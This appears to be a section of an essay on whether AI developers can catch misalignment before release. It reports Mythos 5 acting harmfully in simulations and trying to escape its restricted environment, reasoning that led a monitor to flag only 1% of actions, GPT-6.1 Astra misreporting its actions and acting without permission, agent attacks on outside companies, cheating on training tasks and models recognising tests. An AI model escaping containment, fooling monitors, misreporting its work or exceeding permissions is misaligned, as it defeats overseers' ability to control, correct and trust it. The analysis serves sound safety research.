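Developers have a poor record of noticing misalignment in time. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. A search of about 141,000 records found three of the incidents, which involved six runs, but missed a fourth from January that staff found only in August. At a rate of six in 141,000, a tester who examined 1,000 such runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

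The behaviour had been rare because the situation that led to it was rare. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible assignments that earned reward only if the model accepted failure. Staff found the other version much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, a copy trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

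Developers were therefore able to partly correct the problem. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs of the simulated exercise. Anthropic suspects that cheating in flawed training tasks accounts for much of the difference between models. In a separate simulation based on an attack by OpenAI's agents, none of eight production models attacked an outside company, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

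### The model OpenAI did not release

Developers can also decide not to release a model, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, says it did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

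This is the clearest evidence here against the third prediction. The developers looked for a fault, found it before release and gave up a product because of it. OpenAI had already paused certain frontier training for two weeks that summer after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and had held back some larger runs for longer while it set stricter requirements. It also introduced an alignment test that can stop a model before its own staff use it.

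The decision shows that the tests could catch these faults, but not how many others they would miss. Suppose that 30% of new models have a serious fault, and that a test catches 80% of the faulty ones and passes all the sound ones. About 8% of the models that pass are faulty. If the test catches only 20%, about 26% of those that pass are faulty, which is little better than the 30% without testing. A company can't calculate this percentage for its own models without knowing how many faults it has missed.

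Repeated testing is also a kind of selection, and like a breeder's choices it can leave in place any fault the test doesn't reveal. Faults are more likely to survive this way if the test directly influences training, or if the model has learned to recognise tests. Keeping some tests out of training reduces the risk.

### Testing systems more capable than today's

These results don't consistently get better or worse as models become more capable. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and less honest, while Claude Mythos 5.1 was more cautious than Mythos 5. In one set of tests, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted computing environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Training methods changed along with ability in both cases, so neither comparison can separate their effects. Extending the o3 trend to future models would mean extrapolating from four points in one run.

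A more capable system may also be better at recognising a test. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were not real. They might have behaved well in a real system, or they might have found another excuse to act harmfully. To find out, testers need a simulation that the model can't recognise, which becomes harder to build as models improve. The same problem weakens good behaviour as evidence, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual.

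Changing a model's beliefs through training avoids part of this problem, but Højmark and colleagues are unsure that it will keep working. A sufficiently capable model might detect the change and hide the preferences that the test was meant to reveal. They also had to adjust their training documents many times to get reliable results. If a new model showed no preference for the grader, they would not know whether it had none or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

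Researchers can also read a model's reasoning or look inside its network. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. Tools that read the network's internal activity gave weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Such tools might eventually let developers identify what a model is pursuing without waiting for a situation that reveals it, but investigators at Anthropic still trust them less than the model's own words.

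Conitzer's ants could not forbid actions they could not imagine, and testers also face this problem. Researchers can vary whatever they suspect the system is using as a proxy, as they did with the coin, but their tests will not include an option that only the system can find.

Correction also requires that developers still have control after a failure. When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, the researchers changed the levels and trained another agent. After the security incidents, Anthropic still had its models, its records and the ability to retrain. Researchers can use simulations to test whether a weaker model tries to resist correction, but experiments on weaker models cannot establish whether a much stronger one would succeed.
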